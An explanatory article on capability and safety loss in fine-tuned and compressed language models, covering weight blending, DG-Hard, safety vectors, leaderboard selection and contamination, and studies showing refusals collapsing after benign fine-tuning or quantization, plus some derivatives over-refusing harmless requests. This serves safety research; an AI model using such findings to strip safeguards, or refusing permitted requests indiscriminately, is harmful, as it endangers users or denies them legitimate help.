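$$\theta(a) = \theta_{\text{parent}} + a\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{parent}})$$

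With $a = 0$ this gives the parent, and with $a = 1$ the derivative.

Under ideal conditions, a blend restores a larger fraction of the lost old skills than it gives up of the new skill. Close to a well-trained parent, damage to old skills grows with the square of the distance from the parent, as it does for a single training step. A blend that lies a fraction $a$ of the way from the parent to the fine-tuned model therefore has $a^2$ of the damage that fine-tuning did. If the fine-tuned model is at a minimum of the loss on the new task, the blend also lacks $(1-a)^2$ of the new skill.

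| $a$ | Damage to old skills that remains | New skill that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parent) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 6% |
| 1 (derivative) | 100% | 0% |

A halfway blend has only a quarter of each loss, while a system that sent each question at random to the parent or the derivative would have half.

The calculation assumes that both losses change smoothly along the straight line between the two models, which is not guaranteed. Two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated units and ruins both. Fine-tuning normally leaves the units where they were, so the fine-tuned model should stay in the same low-loss region as its parent. If training moves it to another region, the weights in between may have high loss, and a blend can be worse than either model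 at everything.

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 as WiSE-FT, to keep fine-tuned image models reliable on unfamiliar images. Yong Lin and colleagues then tried it on language models that had lost older skills during training on human preferences, a loss they called the alignment tax. According to Harmon and colleagues, averaging the weights from before and after this training gave the best balance of all the remedies Lin's team compared.

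### When blending works and when it breaks the model

Harmon and colleagues blended three 7-billion-parameter models with their parents and had moderate success with only one, OpenThinker, a reasoning model trained from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5. The table shows each model's accuracy on MMLU, corrected for chance.

| Model | All subjects tested | Liberal arts | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent ($a = 0$) | 66.1% | 73.0% | 65.3% |
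| Blend, $a = 0.2$ | 67.3% | 73.3% | 70.1% |
| Blend, $a = 0.8$ | 62.6% | 66.6% | 63.1% |
| OpenThinker ($a = 1$) | 60.0% | 59.2% | 72.1% |

The blend with $a = 0.2$ did better than the ideal case predicts. It restored everything OpenThinker had lost in liberal arts and kept about 70% of the gain in maths, where the formula gives 36%. The blend with $a = 0.8$ should have kept nearly all of the maths gain, but it scored below both models, so even here performance did not change as smoothly between the two models as the ideal case requires.

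The other two derivatives got worse even when the blend contained only a little of the parent. OpenThinker3 and its parent each answered between 64% and 68% of the MMLU questions correctly, but their blends answered only 32% correctly at $a = 0.2$ and 25% at $a = 0.8$. The blends often repeated words or phrases without ever giving a final answer, as one would expect if a ridge of high loss lay between the two models. Blending Qwen2.5-Coder with its base model also did more harm than good.

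Harmon and colleagues had expected blending to work better, since related models tend to share a low-loss region. They suggest two explanations. One is that these derivatives had moved unusually far from their parents, and the other is that they merged only two models, while earlier work often merged eight or more. The second explanation seems less likely, because two models were enough in the cases where blending succeeded.

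Thede and colleagues found no such collapse when they blended models fine-tuned for legal tasks with their parents, but the more of the parent a blend contained, the more old ability it kept and the less legal skill. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they compared plain blending with five settings of TIES and DARE. Every method lost legal skill as it restored old ability, though the amount lost for a given gain varied. Blending after preference optimization also reduced legal skill. When they blended first and ran preference optimization afterwards, the model regained part of the legal skill and kept some of the restored abilities.

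They conclude that blending restores lost ability only by giving up some of what fine-tuning added. That is right, but even an ideal blend would involve a trade-off. A better test is whether a half-way blend restores clearly more than half of what was lost while keeping clearly more than half of what was gained. This is hard to judge for legal skill, because supervised fine-tuning had raised the Llama model's LegalBench score by less than 10%.

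Abro and Tahir (2026) got better results from plain blending in *Spectral Unforgetting*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven narrow tasks, then tested the 14 resulting models on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. On average, blending reversed 76% of each fall. The worst fall was in a Qwen model trained on medical questions, whose GSM8K score dropped from 93.0% to 1.1%. Blending recovered 92% of that drop, bringing the score back to about 86%.

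The blends also scored 97.5% as high as the derivatives on the tasks the derivatives were fine-tuned for. This figure overstates how much of the fine-tuning survived, because the parents could already do part of each task. Even a competing method that reset 90% of the changed weights reached 77.8%. The main loss was in the 55 results that fine-tuning had improved unintentionally, where blending kept only 56% of the gains.

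### Keeping only the strong parts of a change

Blending shrinks every part of the change by the same factor. Abro and Tahir propose to keep some parts in full and delete the others. Their method, DG-Hard, relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes the change $\Delta$ in a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$\Delta = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The singular value $s_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$, and the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ give its direction. DG-Hard deletes every pattern whose strength is below a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median strength.

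Suppose a change has five patterns with strengths 10, 6, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The median is 1.2 and the threshold is 3.4, so DG-Hard keeps the two strongest patterns unchanged and deletes the other three. A half-way blend would halve all five strengths, to 5, 3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

The reasoning is that training on small random batches leaves noise in the weights. The noise doesn't help with the new task, so training doesn't remove it, but it can disturb old abilities. Random noise spreads over many weak patterns, while what the model has learned should appear in a few strong ones.

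| Method | Falls reversed | Unplanned gains kept | Score on the new task, relative to the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain blending | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |

DG-Hard and plain blending repaired damage about equally well, with a difference within the margin of error, but DG-Hard kept more of the gains. The better method also depended on the model. On Abro and Tahir's overall score, DG-Hard scored higher for six of the seven Qwen derivatives, while plain blending scored higher for four of the seven Llama derivatives and tied for two.

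Noise is probably not the only cause of forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* found that a single direction in each weight change hid most of the old facts. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* traced forgetting in LoRA models to a few new directions that stand out from the rest. DG-Hard would keep such a direction if it was strong enough. It should also leave a LoRA model almost unchanged, because all but a few patterns in a low-rank change have zero strength, which makes the median, and therefore the threshold, zero.

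### Do refusals return along with abilities?

Abro and Tahir also tested how often six of their derivatives refused requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Fine-tuning had lowered the refusal rate in four of them. The largest drop was from 96.0% to 81.0%, in a Qwen model trained on common-sense puzzles, and DG-Hard raised the rate back to 94.5%. Across the four, DG-Hard restored an average of 79% of the lost refusals, almost the same as the 81% it restored for abilities.

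The match is less exact than it looks, because one of the four models had lost only three points, and the average without it is 72%. On a second test, which grades how harmful the answers are, the repair reversed only about half of the decline in the two Llama models that had clearly worsened. The repair also does not always make a model safer. One Qwen model refused 95.0% of harmful requests before medical training and 99.5% after it, but DG-Hard lowered this to 91.5%. In another Qwen model, fine-tuning had raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.8% to 15.6%, and DG-Hard lowered them to 4.0%.

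Other researchers have aimed at refusals directly. They compute a safety vector, the difference between a model with safety training and the same model without it, and add it to the fine-tuned weights:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{ft}} + b\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $b$ sets the strength of the correction. RESTA works this way, while SafeMERGE changes only the layers that have drifted from safe behaviour. Smaller edits should disturb the new skill less, but they work only if researchers have correctly located the weights that matter for safety.

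In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tested many such methods on models fine-tuned with LoRA on harmless data. To make the safety vector, they gave the original chat model extra preference training on helpful and harmless answers. The table shows the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original model | After fine-tuning | With safety vector |
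|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the vector raised the refusal rate by 19 to 21 points, whether fine-tuning had lowered it by 3 points or 29. This looks more like adding a fixed amount of new safety training than restoring what was lost. With the vector added, the maths model refused far more often than the original model. Seth and colleagues warn that a higher rate isn't necessarily better, because the average doesn't separate sensible refusals from indiscriminate ones.

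The effect on task accuracy depends heavily on the method. Seth and colleagues have complete measurements for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on maths and on law. SafeLoRA, which edits the finished weights, raised the maths model's GSM8K score by about nine points. SCRUB, which has no mechanism for preserving abilities, reduced the score to zero, a loss that a developer would miss by checking only refusal rates.

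Repair can also restore one aspect of safety while leaving another damaged. In a case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Repair raised its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests from 87.5% to 93.5%, above the original 91.5%, and improved the quality of its loan decisions. But the share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected trait fell only from 95.8% to 91.7%, still far above the 66.7% measured before fine-tuning. The percentages suggest a test of 24 prompts, in which case only one answer improved.

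None of these experiments measures refusals and abilities separately at a series of values of $a$, so it is unknown whether both return at the same blend. Thede and colleagues average refusals with everything else in their measure of retention. The questions in Harmon and colleagues' safety group for OpenThinker come from MMLU subjects such as moral disputes and business ethics, which test knowledge rather than refusals.

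There is reason to expect refusals and facts to return at different points in the blend, because a model's answer changes only when another answer's score overtakes it. Suppose the parent scores refusing a request 3 units above complying, the derivative scores it 1 unit below, and the gap changes evenly with the derivative's weight $a$. The refusal returns once $a$ falls below 0.75. If the parent scored refusing only 1 unit above complying and the derivative scores it 3 units below, $a$ has to fall below 0.25. The same holds for facts, so the two would return together only if fine-tuning had overturned them by similar margins.

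### Was the lost ability still in the derivative?

A successful blend can't show whether fine-tuning erased an ability or only hid it, because the blend contains part of the parent. At $a = 0$ the blend is the parent, so even a completely erased ability comes back. But blending can show that one set of weights can hold both the old ability and much of the new skill, which means that learning that much of the skill didn't require losing the ability.

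*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that leaves both models unchanged. The fine-tuned model answers first. The parent then receives that answer, with instructions to trust it unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final answer. Across 19 pairs of models, this kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the losses, whereas an ideal half-way blend of the two models would achieve 75% of each.

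The method worked even when one question needed both kinds of skill. When asked in other languages, three models trained to estimate nutrition from English descriptions of meals replied in the right language only 1.9% of the time, compared with 77.3% for their parents. When the parent wrote the final answer, the figure rose to 73.7%, and the estimates stayed nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned models'. However, every answer requires running two models, and because the parent writes the final answer, the result doesn't show what the fine-tuned models retained.

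Better evidence comes from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, who kept the derivative's weights fixed and added no weights from the parent. They attached a small side network that reads the derivative's internal states and corrects the last one before the model picks a word:

$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h_{\text{ft}} + \lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}$$

The gate $\lambda(x)$ depends on the prompt $x$. It should be near 1 for general questions and near 0 for the task the model was fine-tuned on, so that the derivative answers those prompts as before. This lets the method avoid the trade-off in blending, which uses the same weights for every prompt. When the researchers left the correction on for every prompt, general scores rose but scores on the fine-tuned task fell.

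Researchers trained side networks for nine LoRA derivatives of the same parent. They then trained another network to predict a suitable side network from how a derivative's internal states differ from its parent's on 150 general prompts. They used it to repair derivatives from three other domains, which it had not been trained on. The repaired Qwen and Llama models kept 99.5% of their average score on the fine-tuned tasks and reached 93.4% of their parents' average on 15 general tests, up from about 82% before the repair. This recovered a little over 60% of the loss on the general tests.

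The clearest example is a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned to sort voice-assistant commands into seven types. It solved none of the competition problems in MATH, while its parent solved 39.3%. With the side network it solved 35.8%. The side network has fewer than 10 million parameters, about 0.13% of the model's size, and could hardly have learned competition maths by itself. Most of that ability must have survived in the fine-tuned weights, perhaps masked by a tendency to answer everything with a short label.

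The gains on multiple-choice tests are weaker evidence of recovery. The side networks learned from general questions with the correct answers attached, and the repaired models beat their parents on several tests, so some of the gain must be new learning.

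## Do leaderboards hide what community models have lost?

A developer who wants to repair a derivative by blending has to know its parent and notice that something is missing. Both can be difficult with public models. *modelDNA* (2026), which introduces a tool for tracing a model's ancestry from samples of its weights, cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Users often have only a few benchmark scores to judge a model by, and a model can score well on them despite having lost capabilities.

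### How people make and reuse community models

Anyone can download an open model, fine-tune it or merge it with others, and upload the result under a new name. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) counted 845 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of Meta's smallest models, in January 2026. They also counted 617 adapters (small add-on sets of weights, such as those LoRA produces), 230 quantized versions and 25 merges.

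Other people can then use an uploaded model as a parent. Some of the top models on Hugging Face's former leaderboard came from more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. Most people use models with shorter histories. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations away from an original.

Laufer and colleagues found that as a model family grows, developers list fewer languages for their models, moving towards English alone, and write shorter model descriptions. These labels don't measure ability, but a developer who labels a model as English-only has little reason to test whether it can still answer in Korean.

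### The rise and end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, after its staff struggled to reproduce the scores other developers published. The leaderboard tested every submitted model on the same questions under the same conditions. More than two million people visited it within ten months.

By June 2024, Hugging Face had evaluated over 7,500 models, and the tests were becoming less useful. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons: models had reached human level on several tests, some questions contained errors, and some models seemed to have trained on the test questions or very similar ones. Hugging Face switched to six harder tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and instruction following, and began correcting scores for chance. None of the six tests measures refusals or ability in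 languages other than English.

In March 2025, a Hugging Face employee who posts as burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was "retired" and recommended several others. One user replied that those listed only big providers' models, so independent developers had nowhere to compare theirs. Hugging Face's evaluation team now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

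Its replacement collects scores instead of producing them. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) explains that since February 2026, some benchmark pages have displayed results that developers and other users submit. A badge marks scores from runs Hugging Face can verify, but a model's author can hide results. Hugging Face concedes that the system won't stop anyone from training on test questions. Volunteers also run leaderboards for particular uses, and LMArena ranks chat models by the votes of visitors who compare two answers.

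### How luck makes a loss look like a gain

A high rank can be misleading because the score was lucky, the model trained on the test, or it improved at the tested skills by losing others.

Luck matters more when many models compete. Suppose $n$ derivatives all have the same true ability $\mu$, and each score has a standard error of $\sigma$. If $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

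$$\text{score}_i = \mu + \sigma\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] = \mu + z_n\,\sigma$$

Here $z_n$ is the average size of the largest of $n$ such random numbers:

| Models compared | $z_n$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

With 100 models and a standard error of 1 point, the winner's score will on average be 2.5 points too high. If the parent's true score is 60% and every derivative's is 59%, the winner will score about 61.5% and appear to have gained 1.5 points over the parent, although it has lost 1 point.

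A standard error of 1 point is realistic for a single test. The revised leaderboard's maths test had 1,324 problems, so a model that solves 30% of them has a standard error of about 1.3 points. But a gain of 2.5 standard errors from luck is close to the worst case for 100 models. If their true abilities varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, luck would add only about 0.8 points to the winner's score, given a 1-point standard error. Models derived from the same parent also tend to get the same questions right, and luck that they all share doesn't affect which of them wins.

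Developers can also test several variants privately and release one that scored well by luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that one company had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing a model that ranked second. If the variants were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be two standard errors too high. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias disappears quickly because visitors keep casting new votes. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes.

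A test with fixed questions has no new votes to correct a lucky score. Rerunning the test doesn't help much, because the model will mostly give the same answers, including those it got right by luck.

### When test questions leak into training

Training on test material can raise scores much more than luck can. *ConStat* (2024) estimates contamination by comparing a model's score on a benchmark with its performance on other questions that test the same skill. It examined the top three 7-billion-parameter models on the original leaderboard. All three scored over 10% too high on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC relative to a different benchmark, and about 9% too high on GSM8K relative to new questions of the same kind.

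Picking the best-scoring model once could hardly explain that. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the score of a model that solves 70% of them has a standard error of 1.3 points. Even the best of a million equally able models would score only about 6 points above its true accuracy.

However, the result doesn't prove that the developers trained on the test questions. *ConStat* suggests that selection among thousands of models could be responsible, made worse by developers who try many merging settings and keep those with the best benchmark scores. In 2024, Takuya Akiba and colleagues automated this kind of search with an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly varied the most successful merges. A model's answers to fixed questions depend on its weights, so a merge of two models that scored well partly by luck may keep some of their lucky answers, and luck can accumulate over several rounds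 of selection. A merge can also inherit memorised test answers from its parents, even if its maker has never seen the test.

Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* warns that merged models "tend to have scores higher than their actual performance". The leaderboard's maintainers told users that they were adding labels for merges but had paused discussions about contamination while they worked on other software.

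A developer can guard against both luck and contamination by using one set of questions to choose the merge and another to get the score they report. This doesn't show whether the merge got worse at something neither set tests.

### How top models did on new tests

In the 2024 revision, the leaderboard switched to a new set of tests. Hugging Face picked out five of the previous top ten models whose rank stayed relatively stable. Four came from the companies that had trained the original models. The fifth, Smaug-72B, which Abacus.AI had made from an existing model, placed sixth on the new list. At least some derivatives that topped the old leaderboard therefore had real strengths. Other models had done well on GSM8K's school math problems but scored almost zero on the new competition problems.

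The grader caused some of those failures. It accepted a maths answer only if the model ended with one particular sentence, and it misread many sets, intervals and matrices. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that 3,751 models gained 4.66 points on average when Hugging Face re-scored them with a better grader. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, and some models rose by 200 places or more.

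The new tests also suggested that one of Meta's own fine-tuned models had lost ability. After correction for chance, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 19.7% on GPQA, a very hard science test, and its instruction-tuned version scored 4.9%. Hugging Face wondered whether instruction tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. The old leaderboard had no test that difficult, so it couldn't have shown the drop.

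The revision replaced one short list of skills with another. The legal model that Thede and colleagues trained, which got worse in other languages but not on MMLU-Pro, could have looked fine on either version of the leaderboard. No systematic study seems to have tested top-ranked community models and their parents on skills the leaderboard left out, so it is unknown how much those models lost in reaching their rank.

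### A census of small derivatives

Most public derivatives never reach the top of a leaderboard, and their makers publish little about them. Han and Takahashi searched Hugging Face for fine-tuned versions and adapters of four small models and found 2,688. They kept the 1,298 whose descriptions contained keywords about fine-tuning or safety, and used a language model to classify what those descriptions covered. By that classification, 362 named the training data and 147 mentioned safety. Only 65, or 2.4% of the original 2,688, documented the task, the method, the data and safety.

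Han and Takahashi then tested 14 models from two families, including the two instruction-tuned parents, the Llama base model from before instruction tuning, and 11 derivatives. The table shows how each derivative's scores differed from its parent's, in points. Safety is the share of attacks and harmful requests that the model resisted. General ability is the average score on MMLU and BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

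| Purpose or training of the derivative | Safety | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | |
| Content-safety data | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Code | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Removal of refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Calling functions, with safety training | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
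| Step-by-step instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | | | |
| Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Checking other models' output | +0.5 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Tool use, by reinforcement learning | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

General ability fell in all 11 derivatives, by an average of 9.1 points. Safety fell in eight and rose in three, for an average loss of 1.7 points. The makers of one derivative deliberately removed its refusals, and the makers of another deliberately trained it on harmful data. Without these two, the average losses are 10.2 points for general ability and 1.6 for safety. Han and Takahashi report a safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but they count the base model as a derivative. Without it, the loss is 3.1 points.

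These results are only weak evidence against the common claim that safety survives less well than ability. Han and Takahashi gave every model a system prompt with instructions to refuse unsafe requests, which may have raised the safety scores. The model altered to stop refusing lost only 1.9 points, so either the prompt made up for the alteration or the alteration had never worked well. Results also varied widely around the average. The Qwen model with the biggest gain in safety had a 29.7-point drop in the share of harmless requests it accepted, so it may just have refused more requests of every kind.

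The 11 derivatives also do not represent public models in general, because Han and Takahashi picked them by hand from the better-documented ones for variety in tasks and methods.

### Why survivors can look faithful in ability but not in safety

Developers who fine-tune a model several times usually publish the version that scores best. If they test only ability, the published version will have kept more ability than a typical one, but not necessarily more safety.

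Suppose fine-tuning lowers both ability and safety by 5 points on average, and the changes vary between versions with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer makes ten versions and publishes the one that kept the most ability. If $r$ is the correlation between the two changes, the published model's expected changes are

$$\Delta_{\text{ability}} = -5 + 1.54 \times 3 \approx -0.4, \qquad \Delta_{\text{safety}} = -5 + r \times 1.54 \times 3$$

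If the changes are unrelated ($r = 0$), the published model still has the full 5-point loss in safety. With a correlation of 0.5, the safety loss is 2.7 points. Anyone who looked only at published models would conclude that ability is far more heritable than safety, even though fine-tuning had damaged both equally. If versions that learn more also tend to refuse less, $r$ is negative and the gap is even wider.

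Leaderboards add another round of selection, because users choose new parent models from the top of the list. Neither set of tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard measured refusals. Some users even seem to prefer models that refuse less, since one leaderboard listed on Hugging Face's *Hug Contributors Leaderboard* page is called the "Uncensored General Intelligence Leaderboard".

The derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested don't follow this pattern, but they weren't chosen for their rank. The developers of those models may also have tested only the skill they were training, such as calling functions, in which case nothing would have protected general ability either. A direct test would compare published models with the versions their developers discarded, but discarded versions are rarely available. Researchers can avoid this problem by making the derivatives themselves and reporting every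 one, including the failures.

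## Does safety behaviour fade sooner than ability in the same models?

Several research teams have made their own derivatives and measured both safety and ability in each one, so their results don't depend on which versions a developer chose to publish. The choice of tests still affects the results, and some teams tested safety with hundreds of harmful requests but ability only with a rough measure of text quality.

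### What a hundred ordinary examples can do

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. The training data contained no harmful content or refusals. They then gave the models harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, and another language model judged whether each response was safe. They measured ability with MMLU, the school science questions in ARC-Easy, and the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ.

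The table shows their results for full fine-tuning, averaged over two runs. Figures in brackets are the share of the original score that remained. For the two multiple-choice tests, these shares are calculated after subtracting the 25% that guessing would score.

| Model | Safe responses | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 93.8% | 68.6% | 82.2% |
| After 100 examples | 24.6% (26%) | 55.0% (69%) | 70.4% (79%) |
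| After 5,000 examples | 28.8% (31%) | 28.0% (7%) | 55.4% (53%) |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 92.7% | 74.3% | 81.7% |
| After 100 examples | 36.4% (39%) | 69.7% (91%) | 74.5% (87%) |
| After 5,000 examples | 42.1% (45%) | 50.6% (52%) | 66.3% (73%) |

Safety faded sooner than ability in both models. After 100 examples, a run of only 25 weight updates, both had lost far more safety than ability. With 5,000 examples, safety was no worse than with 100, but ability had fallen much further. The Llama model now scored close to chance on MMLU, so it had lost a larger share of its MMLU score than of its safe responses. In the Qwen model, the two shares were almost equal.

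These settings damaged ability as well as safety. MMLU scores fell 14 points after 100 examples, which is more than most developers would accept, and Joshi and colleagues' experiments suggest that gentler settings could have avoided much of the drop.

LoRA gives a more realistic comparison because it left ability largely intact. After 5,000 examples, the Llama model's unsafe responses had risen from 6.2% to 44.8%, although its MMLU score had fallen by only 3.3 points and its BoolQ score had risen. This is the study's clearest case of safety fading while ability largely remains. The Qwen model's unsafe responses, however, rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%, while its MMLU score fell by 2.6 points. After 100 examples, LoRA had hardly changed either model's MMLU score, and unsafe responses had become slightly less common.

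More safety training beforehand gave little protection against full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained the Llama model on about 10,000 additional refusals, which reduced its unsafe responses to zero but lowered its MMLU score by 5.6 points. Fine-tuning it on a hundred ordinary examples then raised its unsafe responses to 59.6%.

A model usually learns to refuse late in its training, while much of its knowledge dates from pretraining, so comparing refusals with MMLU scores also compares newer learning with older learning. Guo and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by training the models on science questions or news articles before training them on the 100 Alpaca examples. Science scores then fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in the Llama model and from 96.1% to 91.4% in the Qwen model. News scores fell from 46.2 to 39.8 in Llama and from 39.4 to 37.9 in Qwen.

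These losses are much smaller than the losses in safety, but most of them don't involve newly learned skills. The Llama model had scored 92.6% on the science questions before any extra training, so the training had taught it nothing measurable on that test. Only the Qwen model had learned a substantial amount about the news, gaining 7.3 points, and it kept about four fifths of that gain. After extra safety training, the same model went from 0% unsafe responses to 67.5%. This one result suggests that models lose refusals more easily than other things they have recently learned.

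### Fine-tuning that left refusals standing

Wu and colleagues, who traced forgetting to the wording of the training answers, found the opposite pattern. They used LoRA to train two chat models on reference solutions to Python problems. The smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, lost an average of 38.2% of its score on other tasks in maths, science and database queries, and even its Python score fell by 21.8%. But it refused 98.8% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test, compared with 98.5% before training. Llama 3 8B also forgot heavily, but its safety behaviour changed very little.

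AdvBench may be too easy to reveal a moderate loss of safety behaviour. Its requests are plainly harmful, and if a model refuses almost all of them, its tendency to refuse may weaken a lot before its answers change. Still, the result shows that refusals are not always lost first when fine-tuning damages a model.

In results from CapTrack, the test suite by Thede and colleagues, whether safety or ability fell more depends on which ability is compared. After preference optimization on legal data, refusals of unsafe requests fell by 7.1% in the Llama models, while the same kind of training lowered reasoning scores by 1.2% and multilingual scores by about 9%. In the Qwen models, refusals fell by 1.1% and tool use by 5.3%.

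The largest multilingual loss in CapTrack, 29.4%, occurred after supervised fine-tuning. It can't be compared directly with the 7.1% fall in refusals, because Thede and colleagues' text gives a figure for the change in unsafe refusals only after preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning also made some models decline more requests, so it does not simply make models more compliant. When a task lacked information that the model needed, Llama models attempted an answer 17.5% less often than before, and Gemma models 54.9% less often. Thede and colleagues note that this may make a model less useful but may also reflect a more cautious default.

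The kind of training data may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Safety collapsed when Guo and colleagues trained on general instructions, but held when Wu and colleagues trained on programming problems. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal data with an equally large general collection and changed nothing else, refusals of unsafe requests declined more than with the legal data, while the effect on abilities was mixed. General instructions resemble harmful requests more closely than programming problems do, so training on them may be more likely to teach a model to answer whatever it is asked. But Guo's and Wu's studies also differ in their models, settings and safety tests, and Thede and colleagues compared general data with legal data, not with programming problems.

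### Quantized models that still write well

In a quantized model, a loss of safety can't be due to the content of new training data. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format. The six models had at most about 7 billion parameters. The formats included AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits, and k-quantization at several levels from 8 bits to 2.

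Kadadekar looked for model versions that a developer might release by mistake because their text still seemed good. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while BERTScore, a measure of text quality, rose or fell by no more than about 2 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
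| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | k-quantization, 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | k-quantization, 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | k-quantization, 2 bits | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Kadadekar tested each version with roughly 100 harmful requests, so chance may explain part of the smallest falls, but it can't explain falls of more than 50 points.

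The table is strong evidence for Kadadekar's practical conclusion that a model needs a safety test even if it writes good text, but much weaker evidence that safety fell more than ability. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how close the words of an answer are in meaning to those of a reference answer, so a fluent answer with one wrong number can score almost as well as a correct one. The rise of 8 points in the smallest Llama model is another reason to doubt the score as a measure of ability, because rounding errors can't have made the model more capable.

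MMLU and ARC would have measured ability better than BERTScore. Kadadekar gave each version questions from both, but the paper reports no separate scores for them. Small models can lose real ability at 4 bits, as a very small Qwen3 model did in Zhou and colleagues' tests of GPTQ. The one-billion-parameter Llama model may have had a similar loss that BERTScore did not detect, though probably a smaller one than its loss of refusals.

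Kadadekar picked the ten versions because safety fell and text quality didn't, so they can't show how often the reverse happens. Across all the versions, none of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had a consistent relationship. The two tended to rise and fall together in some models and move in opposite directions in others.

The format mattered more than the number of bits. With k-quantization at 4 bits or more, refusals changed by less than 3 points in every model, as judged by a language model. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, also stored at 4 bits, are among the ten in the table. In two others, made from the smallest Qwen model, text quality and safety collapsed together. The remaining two, made from Qwen2.5 7B, are not in the table and did not collapse.

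### Rounding the cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded the cache of intermediate results rather than the weights. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, counted how many of the original refusals turned into compliance, and measured perplexity for comparison.

In Mistral 7B, a 4-bit cache raised perplexity by only 3% but turned 15.2% of the refusals on AdvBench into compliance. Llama 3.1 lost only 1.7% of its refusals even with a 3-bit cache, although its perplexity rose to 31, so its ability to predict text suffered more than its safety. Gemma 2 9B kept almost all its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits, where its perplexity also became far worse.

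In Qwen2.5 7B, safety and text prediction failed together at a much milder setting. With a 6-bit cache, perplexity was 1,803 times its original value, and with a 4-bit cache the model lost 90.3% of its refusals. The same model tolerated 4-bit weight rounding better than the others in Kadadekar's study, so a model that is robust to one kind of compression can still be unusually fragile under another.

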